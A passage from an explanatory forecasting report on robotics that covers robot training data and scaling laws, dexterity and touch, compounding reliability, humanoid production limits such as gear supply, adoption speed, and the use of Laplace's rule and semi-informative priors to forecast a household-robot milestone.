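|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The movements are ones the robot can really make | Every hour takes a robot and an operator, who feels little of what the robot touches |
| People wearing cameras or using handheld grippers | Cheap, fast and varied | Human hands differ from robot hands |
| Simulation | Years of practice in a few hours | Complicated tasks are hard to simulate realistically |
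| Robots already at work | Real conditions and real failures | Few robots do useful work yet |

Simulation has worked best for walking. According to Understanding AI, Figure had a virtual copy of its robot practice over millions of attempts, then installed the resulting program on a physical robot, which could walk. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one program on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots it had never practiced on. A simulator for walking has to model the robot's body and the ground accurately, while one for laundry also has to model cloth. That is probably one reason progress came earlier in running than in folding.

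Data recorded from people is growing fastest. Around 2023 the largest research datasets held a few tens of hours of robot data, according to the researcher Karl Pertsch in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, and a shared collection he helped organize held about 2,000. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, and the startup announced that data no longer limited robotics. Five months later the startup had more than half a million hours, mostly from people wearing low-cost recording devices. *HumanNet* (2026) describes a collection of one million hours of human video.

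Generalist's collection was therefore doubling in under six months, about as fast as the datasets for language models have grown since the early 2010s, but it started from a much smaller base. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, calculates that a person would need about 100 million hours to read the text used to train a language model, which is 200 times Generalist's total in April. That assumes a little over two trillion tokens, and the largest models now use tens of trillions, so the real ratio is probably above 1,000. The comparison is only a rough guide, because an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of movement.

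### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the data or computing that went into it. Generalist uses the most common form, a power law:

L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

L is the error on recordings the model has not seen, D is the amount of training data, and Dc and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. The formula has the same form as the experience curve, with data in place of units built. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7 percent, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

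Some of these curves for language models hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to the review *Physical AI* (2026). This regularity let developers estimate how much better a larger model would perform before paying for it. A scaling law contains no dates, however, so anyone forecasting when a robot will reach some level of skill also has to assume how fast the data will grow.

### What the robot studies found

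Five studies since November 2025, four of them discussed above, deliberately varied the data or computing and then tested the results on real robots. The fifth, *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed and changed only the amount of human video.

| Study | What increased | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI | Recorded activity, up to 270,000 hours | Higher success in blind comparisons, up to 99% on some tasks |
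| Zheng and colleagues | Human video, 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 on five tasks |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Recordings from handheld grippers, 0 to 20,000 hours | Success rose from 26% to 75% on four tasks |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | Human video, 0 to 7,831 hours | Success rose at every step on four tasks |
| Zholus and colleagues | Computing, by a factor of nearly 5,000 | The largest model reached 67% on grasping, 50% on lifting and 27% on picking and placing |

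The neatest curve is the one from Nvidia. Zheng and colleagues fitted the error in predicting human hand movements as

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper gives D in hours, but the formula makes sense only if D is in thousands of hours, since otherwise the error at 20,000 hours would be negative. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The fit is almost perfect (R² = 0.998), but it uses only five amounts of data.

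The formula can't hold forever, because it predicts zero error at about 3 million hours of data. At the 2026 pace, someone may collect that much within a few years, so the line has to flatten fairly soon. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, lists three open questions about this result: how far the trend extends, how much of the gain depends on a robot hand shaped so much like a human one, and whether the method works equally well for hands shaped very differently.

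Meta's study is the best evidence that a robot scaling law can forecast results. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), then tested it on models of 4 and 8 billion. It predicted their errors more closely than a plain power law did. The curve also implies that the models are near the lowest error they can reach with the available data, about 15,000 hours of video, so more computing alone would help little.

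Abilities also appeared in a consistent order as computing grew. The simulated robot first learned to move its arm to a position, then to carry an object there, then to reach around an obstacle. It learned to push an object toward a target only with about 100 times the original computing.

Model size matters too. Generalist AI found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as it added data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. It hasn't published its value of α, so outsiders can't calculate how much more data its method would need.

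The number of hours recorded probably overstates how much a robot can learn from them. *Teach and Grow* (2026) summarizes large experiments in which new rooms and new objects often helped more than extra repetitions of the same scene. *Physical AI* points out that robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data, and *Mind to Hand* (2025) finds that a law in which each repetition adds less than the last fits robot learning well. A company that wants its robots to keep improving along the curve has to keep recording in new kitchens and workshops.

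### Unfamiliar rooms and objects

A robot that works only in the laboratory where it trained isn't much use, so the better tests use new surroundings. The Xiaomi study measured its 75 percent success rate in rooms and with objects that the model had never seen, though the model had trained on the four kinds of task, such as putting away shoes and packing a bag. The first 2,500 hours of recordings raised success from 26 to 53 percent, while the last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added only 6 points. A larger model raised success to 79 percent.

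New combinations of skills are harder. On RoboCasa365, a test in simulated kitchens, the same model succeeded at 80 percent of single skills, 57 percent of familiar multi-step tasks and 32 percent of multi-step tasks it had not trained on. That was the best result at the time, and the previous best on the untrained tasks was 15 percent. On RoboDojo, a broader simulated test, the model succeeded only 14 percent of the time.

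Few groups test one another's models on real robots. The Meta team tested π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, on a robot arm in its own laboratory. π0.5 completed 53 percent of pick-and-place attempts but none of the lifting attempts, even though pick-and-place also requires lifting. The team suspects that the word "lift" was rare in π0.5's training instructions. It also warns against comparing these scores directly with those of its own model, which works from pictures of the goal instead of text.

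Physical Intelligence offers its newer models to other companies, which upload their own recordings to adapt a model to their robots and tasks (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). No outside group appears to have tested any company's model in a large number of unfamiliar homes, the test that would matter most for a household robot.

### If a person can do it by remote control

People who expect robotics to progress as software has can point to what robots can already do under human control. In the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant notes that operators steering existing robots can fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms, and that the robots are not very expensive compared with salaries. If a cheap program could steer the same robots as well as a person does, with the same cameras and the same few hours of practice,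 they would be very profitable immediately. That would mean that robots lack software.

The argument is right that if a person can do a chore through a robot, the robot's motors, hands and cameras are good enough for that chore. But it doesn't show whether they are good enough for chores that operators can't do, and it leaves out cost. Others in the discussion reply that affordable robots are slow and fragile and need a lot of maintenance, that people are still far cheaper for many jobs, and that a machine built for one purpose often beats a general one.

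Supporters answer that good software makes cheap hardware more useful, because it needs fewer sensors and less carefully arranged surroundings. Some evidence supports this. In April 2026 Generalist AI said that its newer model, GEN-1, folds a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took 34 with identical boxes, and that it can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. People controlling a robot are slow partly because they can't feel what the robot touches, see its hands clearly or act without delay, so their performance may understate what the hardware can do.

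A forecaster can apply this test chore by chore. If an operator can do the job at a useful speed with a robot already on sale, software trends are a reasonable guide. If no operator can, someone has to invent better hardware first, and the slower progress of fusion, synthetic cells and humanoid robots is more relevant.

### Brooks and the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks thinks the curves measure the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that when machine learning had its great successes in speech, images and text, engineers already had good ways to capture and store the signal, because people had long wanted to telephone one another, take photographs and write things down. Nobody has built anything comparable for touch.

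Human hands rely heavily on touch. Each has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took about four times as long. A video of her hands would show the movements but not what she felt. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

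He also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says teleoperated training leaves out force at the wrists, fine control of the fingers, touch, and precision better than one to three centimeters. Folding a towel needs none of these, so it makes a good demonstration. Holson proposed harder tasks for a "humanoid Olympics", such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out.

Later results have weakened the argument but not refuted it. The Nvidia team's robot used three cameras, including two on its wrists that faced its palms, and the paper lists no touch sensors. The robot could separate one card from a tight deck, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid with a syringe, though not every time. In the Xiaomi study, pretraining helped most on tasks with a lot of contact. It raised success at putting away shoes from zero to 75 percent, and to 92 percent with the largest model. In December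 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that it had fine-tuned its latest model to solve a series of very difficult tasks, which it called a "Robot Olympics".

The match experiment can support either side. The woman lit the match, so a person can partly replace fingertip sensation with sight and patience. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers, and a robot that learns from video alone doesn't have that information.

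Brooks responds to impressive videos by arguing that a robot hand that does one task well usually can't do the next. Most of the results above required separate training for each task, but that requirement is shrinking. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tested a model on ten short tasks, including opening jars and unzipping pouches. The model succeeded 59 percent of the time after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83 percent after ten small adjustments based on five minutes of data. These tasks are simple, but a year earlier robots generally needed far more practice to learn a new one.

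Companies could also start to record touch. Brooks praises an MIT device that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors alongside the wearer's own and records contact as the person works. If he is right about touch, developers would have to collect much of their data again, since ordinary video of hands doesn't record it. That would delay the rise in robot ability by years but wouldn't end it.

More data will not make a weak robot hand stronger. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* cites a lifting capacity of 9 kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2 hand and 4 kilograms for the Shadow hand, whose maker calls it the most advanced of its kind, while an average man can lift 20 kilograms or more in each hand. One robot hand on the market has 17 touch sensors and one from Unitree has 94. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. This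 fits Tesla's trouble with the hands of Optimus, and software trends are of little use in forecasting when that trouble will end.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

Even where the curves hold, succeeding at one step is different from completing a whole job. If a robot succeeds at each of a job's *n* steps with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes the job with probability p^n.

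| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

This is the main reason demonstrations are so far ahead of useful work. A laboratory needs only one successful attempt to show, and a robot that finishes a 50-step job 61 percent of the time has about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A customer who buys the same robot has to deal with a failure in about two jobs out of five, and may have to pay someone to watch for them.

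The warehouse robot from the first section works for 15 minutes between failures. If each step takes ten seconds, that is 90 steps, so the robot succeeds at about 98.9 percent of them. To last an eight-hour shift, it has to get through 2,880 steps, which requires a success rate of about 99.97 percent. That means failing one thirty-second as often.

That improvement may take a very large amount of data. Xiaomi's last doubling of data cut failures from 31 to 25 percent, or by about a fifth. If every further doubling did the same, reaching 1 percent would take about 15 more doublings and over 600 million hours of recordings. Making them would take people wearing the devices more than 300,000 years of full-time work. This is a rough calculation from a single doubling on four tasks, but it shows why robots can keep improving with more data and still be far from a usable product.

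Generalist reached a high success rate faster on the tasks it chose. Its 2025 model succeeded 64 percent of the time on average. Five months later, GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time, with about an hour of robot data for each task. Failures fell 36-fold while the company's data roughly doubled, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better algorithms, practice on the task itself and more computing. Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent, and that others would need an even higher rate or more speed to be useful.

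GEN-1's long runs are more informative than the average. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. A robot with a 99 percent success rate would do that about once in 70 million tries, so GEN-1's true rate on blocks must be higher, probably above 99.8 percent. It also folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, which a 99 percent robot would do 42 percent of the time. If Generalist picked its best runs to show, the robot is somewhat less reliable than they suggest. The T-shirt run seems to be the closest anyone has come to the laundry task in the 2016 survey, but it covers one type of garment, and Generalist doesn't compare the robot with a store employee.

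The formula underestimates the success rate of robots that can correct their mistakes. If a robot notices every failed step and a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, one retry raises the success rate of each step from 99 to 99.99 percent, and that of the 50-step job from 61 to 99.5 percent. GEN-1 can put down a badly held washer and grip it again. Such recovery may raise success rates more than several doublings of data would, but it doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as dropping a glass.

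### Would AI researchers speed this up?

Robots also take longer to test as they become more reliable. To be fairly confident that a robot fails less than 1 percent of the time, a team has to see about 300 successes in a row. For 0.1 percent it has to see about 3,000, which takes 50 hours if each attempt lasts a minute. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate makes the test ten times longer, unless the team uses more robots.

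AI systems that do research could therefore help robotics less than they help other software. Inference Magazine argues that an automated researcher can test an improved AI model entirely on a computer, while an improved robot program needs expensive trials in the real world. If robot trials take 40 percent of the time in each development round, and AI makes everything else ten times faster, each round would take 46 percent as long, so development would go only about twice as fast.

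The speedup would be larger if researchers could skip most of the trials. In both the Nvidia and the Meta studies, an error that can be computed without a robot closely tracked success on the robot. If automated researchers used that error to discard bad ideas and needed only a quarter of the usual trials, each round would take 16 percent as long, making development about six times faster.

Prediction accuracy isn't always a safe guide to ability. When Zholus and colleagues first tried the obstacle task, smaller models often beat larger ones, although the larger models predicted better. Performance rose regularly with model size only after the team trained the models to predict further ahead. Prediction accuracy is also likely to be least reliable as a guide to rare failures, which matter most once a robot is already good.

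Better simulators might help more, and AI could help to write them. GEN-1.5 has performed a task on a real robot after a demonstration given entirely in simulation. Hardware development is harder to speed up with AI. ARIA, a British research agency, funds work on artificial muscles and touch-sensitive skins. An AI system could propose materials and layouts for these, but someone still has to make the skin and test whether it survives a month of hard use.

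A reader of Inference Magazine objects that an AI as capable as a person could learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, as people do, without first inventing better robot-training methods. If so, AI could quickly take over the jobs that operators can already do by remote control, at least where the robots are cheap and sturdy enough. Jobs that even a skilled operator can't do by remote control would still have to wait for better robot hands.

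## How fast could working robots spread?

Even if humanoid robots became dexterous enough to do most manual jobs, companies would still have to build millions of them, and customers would have to fit them into their work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how fast production could grow if demand were almost unlimited and ordinary engineers, managers and workers ran the factories.

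### Extending a young curve

Denain and Rivière started with how many robots companies made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing since 2022. They then extended each trend to 2031.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time to double | Extrapolated total, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 75 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 24 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | None given |
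| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 312 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 593 million |

The last column appears to count every robot made up to 2031. At a 42-month doubling time, yearly output of wheeled robots would reach only about 108 million by then.

Denain and Rivière distrust their own figure for humanoids. A company that makes only a few hundred robots can easily double its output, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because customers use them for inspection and security.

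If humanoid output doubles every six months, it quadruples every year, from 16,000 robots in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research also counted 16,000 for 2025, so its 2026 figures are the fairest check. According to DIGITIMES, Counterpoint recorded more than 38,000 shipments by the end of September, about 16,000 of them in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000. Reaching 64,000 would take about 26,000 shipments in the fourth quarter.

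A total of 54,000 would be a near miss for 2026. Over five more years, the same small difference in growth becomes enormous.

| Time to double | Made in 2026 | Made in 2031 | Total, 2025 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64,000 | 66 million | 87 million |
| 6.8 months (54,000 in 2026) | 54,000 | 24 million | 34 million |
| 9 months | 40,000 | 4 million | 7 million |
| 12 months | 32,000 | 1 million | 2 million |

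Three years of data is too little to distinguish reliably between the top two rows, and Denain and Rivière themselves expect the doubling time to lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027.

### What wars did to production

To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became useful, Denain and Rivière looked at products for which a war had caused a jump in demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after the jump. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

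| Product | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

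They settled on a speedup of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they considered most comparable, which excluded rubber (the largest jump) and drones (the smallest).

They then imagined a demand shock at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Output that doubles every nine months grows 2.5-fold each year. A speedup of 1.4 raises that to 3.5-fold, and a speedup of 2.2 raises it to 5.5-fold. After three years, annual output would be between 9 and 34 million, which they give as roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

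Denain and Rivière don't know whether wars are an optimistic or a pessimistic guide. A machine that could replace manual workers might attract far more money than tanks did, but wartime governments could order car factories to make something else. Output took off in all six cases, so the range is little help in estimating how often such efforts fail. Synthetic rubber may be the closest match, because the industry hardly existed beforehand. It took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

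### Factories and gears

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think new robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States could take six to ten months. Until the new factories open, robot output can't grow much faster than it does now.

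Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory, to estimate roughly how much factory space humanoid production would need. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 robots a year, with a target of 10,000. If it reaches 60 percent of that target, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

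Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build those plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The second estimate may be much too low. RoboFab is expected to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Large factories usually need fewer workers per unit, but they would have to use about 85 percent fewer to bring the total down to even 120,000.

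Gears are a tighter limit. A robot's motors spin fast but weakly, so each major joint needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. The Jamestown Foundation says a humanoid needs 20 to 30 of them. The robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list has 22 reducers of three kinds.

| Reducer | Typical use | Per robot | World output per year | Robots that output could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
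| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 6 | 3 million | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 4 | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 | 12 million | 1 million |

Current gear output therefore caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 figure. The real cap is lower, because makers of other machines buy the same gears. Torque sensors and the encoders that measure joint positions would become the next limits, at about 1.25 million robots a year. Cameras and batteries are plentiful enough that they hardly limit production.

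The cap set by reducer supply should rise, because reducers need accuracy only to within micrometers, compared with nanometers for computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. On current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030. They think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a sudden surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

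Their parts list assumes fairly simple hands, however. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copy that approach, each robot might need three times as many reducers. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, today's output would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year. The limit on production therefore depends on how engineers make robots dexterous. Gears will be less of a problem if better software lets robots do delicate work with simple grippers, as Physical Intelligence has shown for some tasks, but the shortage will get worse if useful work requires hands as complicated as Tesla's.

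### What factories could make by 2030

Building new factories would take much of 2028, which leaves about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière give these yearly rates for that date.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs unusual luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | Around 20 million |
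| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

All of these depend on a breakthrough by the end of 2027, so they are not forecasts. Market forecasts assume less progress. IDC forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids for 2030, about as many as today's gear makers could equip if they sold only to humanoid makers.

Bank of America expects 1.2 million humanoid robots in 2030, up from 90,000 in 2026, a growth rate of 86 percent a year (Fortune, 2026). The starting figure now looks far too high. The same growth rate from 54,000 would give about 650,000 in 2030.

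### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots, because they think it would matter only after companies had deployed many capable ones. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, is about what might happen then. In its scenario, AI would first direct human workers and raise physical output perhaps tenfold. Robots would then take over the remaining physical work, including building factories and making parts for more robots.

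Forethought estimates in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double at the start:

1. **From factories.** US manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and machines each year, so they could replace all of that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
2. **From wages.** A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about five months. The cost of building new factories in a hurry raises this to one or two years, and cheap AI planning lowers it to about one.

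Both estimates are generous. The factory estimate assumes manufacturers put all their output into new factories and machines and sell nothing to consumers. The wage estimate uses today's wages, but millions of robots competing for the same jobs would lower the value of their work. Forethought's conclusions range from "on the order of a year" in the main text to a few years in an appendix.

The growth could then speed up. Forethought expects robots to follow an experience curve and argues that halving their cost would also halve the doubling time. It expects this to happen after every one to five doublings. Let *T* be the first doubling time and *k* the number of doublings needed to halve the cost. The first *k* doublings take *kT* years, the next *k* take half as long, and so on:

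kT × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2kT

The sum is finite, so on paper the number of robots would reach any limit within 2*kT* years. If *k* is 3, that is six years when the first doubling takes one year and 18 years when it takes three. If *k* is 5 and the first doubling takes three years, it is 30 years. Forethought expects doubling times to stop falling once they reach days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

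The argument fails if one necessary input doesn't get cheaper, because that input would then limit the pace. Forethought concedes this. It also takes its learning rates from other industries because it found no trustworthy data for robots. Robot workers might also add little at first. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, the early limits are gears and the time it takes to open a factory, not labor, since even 800,000 workers would not be hard to find worldwide.

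A self-expanding industry would also need robots that can do every job in the chain, from mining to wiring. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued that if AI could operate today's robot bodies well enough, it might soon have many of them. The journalist Timothy Lee doubted that the bodies were good enough, because current humanoids are far worse than people at handling objects.

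### How fast customers adopt

Robots still have to find users, and Brooks thinks this takes decades even when a product works. His example from software is Linux, a free version of the operating system Unix, which dates from 1969. Linux appeared in 1991, and computer science students everywhere knew it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Electric cars are a closer comparison, since they are physical products that already work. Brooks notes that they made up less than 8.5 percent of US car sales in 2025, even though buyers had rushed to use a subsidy before it ended.

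In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that no technology has ever come close to spreading as fast as one chief executive promised humanoids would, reaching 10 percent of US households by 2030. Production figures support him. The promise requires about 13 million robots. If output grew smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the top of Epoch's plausible range, factories would make about 7.5 million humanoids in those three years. Even if output reached 15 million a year by the end of 2030, they would make only about 10 million, too few to keep the promise even if every robot went to an American home. 1X, which sells a home humanoid, aims to make 10,000 in the first year of its new factory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

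Brooks's wider rule is less secure. He considers Falcon 9's growth of 38 percent a year very high for a complex technology, and Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, almost the same pace. At that pace, 54,000 humanoids in 2026 would grow to only about 200,000 in 2030. But humanoid shipments more than tripled this year. Their growth will probably slow as the base gets larger, though not necessarily to 38 percent by 2030.

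Employers could also adopt humanoids faster than they adopted electricity or computers, which forced them to reorganize their work. Humanoids are meant to fit workplaces designed for people. If they do, a warehouse could replace one worker at a time without moving its shelves. An early test will come in 2027, when Counterpoint Research expects logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72 percent of the humanoids installed, compared with about 18 percent for factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026.

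### What forecasters expect

Denain and Rivière published their study alongside a series of questions on Metaculus, a site where people post and update forecasts. The table shows four of these questions, posted by the user exmateriae, as they stood on December 5, 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will a state or organization launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
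| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| When will general-purpose robots put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| How many criteria for wide use of robots in US homes will be met before 2033? | 3.77 | 18 |

With so few forecasters, one or two people could shift any of these numbers. The 80 percent is striking because investors put only $4.3 billion into humanoid robotics in 2025, by Bank of America's estimate. But a government or company could launch such a project without spending the full amount.

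The date for the house matters more for the arguments about speed, because a robot industry that expands itself has to build its own factories. If robots can't build a small house alone until 2032, Forethought's scenario is unlikely to start before then. On another Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, the estimate in June 2026 was August 2030. If robots become useful enough to set off a rush of orders around then, the rush would come more than two and a half years later than in Epoch's scenario, and the 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be reached in about 2033 instead of 2030.

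Forecasters have been much more optimistic about home robots. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected buyers worldwide to buy a total of 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031. Even with a breakthrough in 2027 and output rising to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, factories would make only about 3.1 million humanoids for all purposes in those three years.

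## How do you turn this evidence into a probability?

The chief executive of one humanoid company has promised robots in 10 percent of US households by 2030, while Rodney Brooks expects no home robot to be on sale before that year. Neither gave a probability. A forecaster can work one out from the evidence on both sides, as the example here does for one milestone. Some of the inputs have not been measured, so the example uses invented values for those and labels them.

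### A milestone with written conditions

Suppose the question is whether a company will sell a robot that does household chores unaided in unfamiliar homes by the end of 2031, about five years from now. These are invented resolution criteria:

- By December 31, 2031, a company has delivered the robot to households that paid for it.
- The robot can empty a dishwasher, wash and fold a basket of clothes, clear and wipe a table, tidy a floor and make a bed.
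- Independent testers set it 60 chores in each of 50 homes that neither the robot nor its developer has seen, and it fails at no more than 3 of the 3,000.
- Nobody steers or advises the robot while it works.

Three failures in 3,000 chores is a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If a household gives its robot ten chores a day, a 10 percent failure rate means about one failure a day, and a 0.1 percent rate means about one every three months. The ban on remote help matters because, as Brooks wrote in January 2026, humanoid makers' plans for working in customers' homes all relied on a person operating the robot remotely.

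### Laplace's rule

A forecaster can start with only the fact that people have tried for years to build such a robot and haven't succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the opposite problem of how sure people can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that an event has the same unknown chance on every trial, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials without the event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it happens on the next one.

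If each year is a trial, the chance of another year without success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the year after that it is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Over *m* years, nearly everything cancels:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of success within *m* years is whatever remains:

m/(n + m + 1)

Brooks's group at MIT began building its first humanoid in 1992, 34 years ago. With *n* = 34 and *m* = 5, the rule gives 5/40, or 12.5 percent. A forecaster could change only the starting year, to 2022, roughly when developers began to put large models trained on text and images into robots. Then *n* is 4, and the rule gives 5/10, or 50 percent.

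The length of a trial also affects the answer. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule puts the chance of another ten years without one at 67 percent if a trial is a decade, but 52 percent if it is a year. Their corrected rule gives the same answer whatever the unit. After *T* years without success, the chance of success in the next *t* years is t/(T + t). For the household robot this gives 12.8 percent counting from 1992 and 55.6 percent counting from 2022, so the correction barely narrows the gap between the two start dates.

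Sevilla and Erdil also warn that both versions perform especially badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short, as is the case with a count that starts in 2022.

### Why the start date matters so much

The same trouble arises in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant maker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money. Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the count of years without AGI starts in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and 43 percent if it starts in 2000.

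Davidson traced the problem to the rule's starting estimate. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a project a 50 percent chance of success in its first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. In 1992 it would have given Brooks and his students even odds of building a robot housekeeper within a year. Because the starting estimate is so high, only years of failure can bring it down, so the result depends heavily on how many of those years a forecaster counts.

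His remedy is a semi-informative prior, a starting estimate that borrows some information from comparable projects. The forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, and each year of failure then lowers it. In the version Davidson prefers, the arithmetic reduces to a small change in Laplace's formula. If *M* is the number of years within which success seemed as likely as not at the outset, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

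m/(M + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where *M* is 1.

To choose a better value, Davidson looks at several reference classes and considers the most relevant to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is trying to build. He lists 11 past examples, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the list has its own selection problem and probably makes ambitious goals look easier than they are. Partly for that reason, he settles on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 for AGI, which makes *M* 299.

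| Even odds of success within | Count from 1992 | Count from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Laplace's rule) | 12.5% | 50% |
| 20 years (invented) | 8.5% | 17% |
| 75 years (median of Davidson's class) | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| 299 years (his central estimate for AGI) | 1.5% | 1.6% |

With a 75-year wait, the start date changes the answer by less than two percentage points, so the disagreement is about how hard the goal is. A household robot seems easier than AGI and perhaps easier than most of the 11 examples, so the table includes a hypothetical 20-year wait.

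The start date still needs a reason, and Davidson's test is that we should learn very little about the chance of success after that date from failure before it. Supporters of 2022 can argue that no robot of the 1990s could have learned a chore from recordings, so the failures of that time are no evidence about today's robots. Supporters of 1992 can reply that weak hands and the danger of falling were obstacles then and still are. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial.

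A compromise is to give the early years less weight. Davidson weighted each of the nearly 7,000 years between 5000 BC and 1956 by population, economic growth or technological progress, which made them count as between 139 and 220 trials in total. If each year from 1992 to 2022 counts as a fifth of a recent year (an invented figure), *n* is 10 and Laplace's rule gives 31 percent.

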